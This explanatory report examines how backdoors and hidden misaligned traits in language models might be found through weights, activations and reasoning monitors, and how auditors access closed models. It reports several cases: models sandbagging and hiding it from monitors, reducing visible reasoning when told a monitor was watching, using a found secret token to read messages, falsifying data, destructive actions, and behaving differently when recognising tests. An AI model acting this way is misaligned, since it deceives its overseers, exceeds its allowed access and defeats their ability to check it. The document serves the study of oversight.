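The method was less reliable when the attacker's response varied. In a test with six models that had learned to write insecure code when triggered, it found a working trigger for most but not all of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that it could miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that merely resemble the trigger.

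*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's first step on a trigger of this kind, users writing obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers had the backdoored model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and another model judged only one to be related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", but its tone wasn't obsessive, so it wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

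At that rate, generating ten times as many texts would produce about ten related ones, and possibly none would meet the condition. The paper's detection score ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, between two numerical strings unrelated to the backdoor. An auditor who read the top few results might notice the subject, but would still have to work out that the user's tone mattered too.

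### The gap between test models and frontier models

Researchers have tested weight-based methods mostly on small models or narrow fine-tunes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), small models learned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and ignore any wrong answer the user suggested. In the poisoned examples, the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" and the models learned to agree with the user's suggestion.

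This experiment shows why a developer might want to inspect the weights. A successful backdoor leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary questions at about 88%, so a standard accuracy test would miss it. But the fine-tuning covered only one simple task, which makes anything unusual in the weight difference easier to find. Broad training changes the weights for many reasons at once, and in earlier tests, ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in a model's average activations.

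A frontier model also has no single fine-tune to isolate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes made at many stages of training to improve the model's behaviour, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. An auditor who subtracted the pre-trained weights from the final ones would get the combined effect of all later training.

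Methods that train a language model to read weights also require a separate reader for each base model. If each of the 100,000 adapters in the largest *LoRAcles* training set took ten minutes to train, training them all would take nearly two years on one machine or a week on 100 machines. Adapters for a much larger model would take longer. The researchers think their method may also need refinement before it benefits from more adapters.

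A developer might have to repeat this work several times a year. Anthropic, for example, released system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, in February, April, June and July 2026. A reader for one of these models might be useless for the next if the base model had changed. Weight Oracles also can't yet read models of this size.

The developer also needs a clean model for comparison, but it can't be certain that earlier versions of its own models are free of hidden traits. Comparisons of behaviour have the same weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports the model's release partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. If both models had the same undetected trait, comparing them might not reveal it.

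### What OpenAI checked before releasing Astra

OpenAI already has a production check for misaligned behaviour, but it is based on what the model does and writes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra went through an alignment evaluation that could block its use inside the company. The published results come from tests of its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

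In the largest test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra complete the last step of each in a simulation. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra used a secret access token it found in a running service to read messages. A developer can check a finding like this in the transcript and train the model not to repeat it. Both steps are much harder when the finding is an unusual singular value.

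False alarms are a problem for this kind of monitoring too. OpenAI reserves the monitor's highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, the monitor has assigned that level only in false alarms and in tests OpenAI staged to check it.

Reading the chain of thought is also becoming less reliable. When users told Astra how to write its reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters, it followed the instruction in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI told the models to deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

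These results show what Astra can do when told to hide its reasoning, but they don't show that it does so on its own in ordinary use. In a separate test, however, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

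Astra can also do more without writing out any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra solves about half of the competition maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. If the increase is real, a model could do more of the reasoning behind a harmful action in its activations alone, where a monitor that reads text can't detect it.

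OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought, and it is investigating ways to monitor activations. It says it won't accept further loss of monitorability past a certain limit without new evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The alignment and monitorability results in the Astra system card don't include a search of the weights for hidden traits.

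### What Anthropic looks for inside its models

Anthropic already uses interpretability in its pre-release assessments, mainly by reading activations. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it used activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs show how a model's internal features influence one another and the model's output on a particular prompt.

*White-Box Interpretability* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview. The features it found include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These labels could help a researcher understand why the model took a suspicious action, but the autoencoder covered only one layer of one version of the model.

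Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents a tool made by training one copy of Claude to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The description should then contain much of the information in the activations, although it could still be inaccurate or hard to understand. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. The fault was already visible in the model's replies, so the tool helped explain a known problem rather than discover a hidden one.

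Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, came closer to a search for a hidden trait. Researchers worry that a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. Its bad behaviour would then appear only outside tests, which makes this kind of hidden trait particularly hard to find by testing. In the main behavioural audit, the model mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1% of conversations, but it could have recognized a test without mentioning it.

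The researchers therefore suppressed the activations that represent being evaluated and ran the model again. All Things How reports that deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. The experiment doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 was hiding anything, because changing a model's activations can disrupt its behaviour in other ways. For example, steering the AuditBench models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have. Anthropic said the result needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

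Interpretability also contributed to the assessment of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic found evidence in the model's internals that it represented these actions as transgressive. This made the behaviour more worrying than an ordinary mistake. Anthropic nevertheless released the closely related Fable 5 for general use.

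In these examples, internal evidence helped researchers explain a model's behaviour and find the source of a fault, but there is no sign that it stopped a release. Anthropic also doesn't depend on any one test. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusions about sabotage partly on a pre-release alignment assessment and partly on reasons to expect a low risk, including experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned research model. These reasons are arguments that p is small in the formula at the start of this section. If they are right, a detector needs an even lower false positive rate for most of its alarms to be correct.

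Interest in these methods extends beyond AI companies. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two analysts from the bank Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. But monitoring a model in use is a different task from deciding whether to release it, and a bank that uses another company's closed model can't inspect its activations or weights without that company's help.

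### Who can inspect a closed model?

Because only the developer has the weights of a closed model, an outside auditor depends on whatever access the developer provides. The evaluation company Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them.

Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra. In a simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But at the highest reasoning setting, it mentioned in 50.6% of its samples that it might be being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had so little time.

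The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time and couldn't finish testing how easily Astra can evade monitoring during longer tasks. In some long simulated cyberattacks, the institute was missing up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning. The system card's accounts of the alignment tests by Apollo and the institute include no mention of access to activations or weights.

Even if auditors had the weights, a three-day audit would leave them no time to train a reader for a new base model. The developer would have to build the reader beforehand or give the auditors earlier access.

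Security is a strong reason for developers not to hand over weights to auditors. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. OpenAI has strengthened protection of Astra's weights by encrypting them and restricting access, because it considers the model capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance. Sending copies to several auditors would create more opportunities for theft.

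An auditor could instead give the developer a program to run on the weights and receive only the results. This could work for simple statistics, which take up far less space than the weights and reveal much less about the model. It would be harder for an open-ended investigation, in which each finding can lead to another test, because the developer would have to approve each new program. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that the developer ran the program on the same weights it later released.
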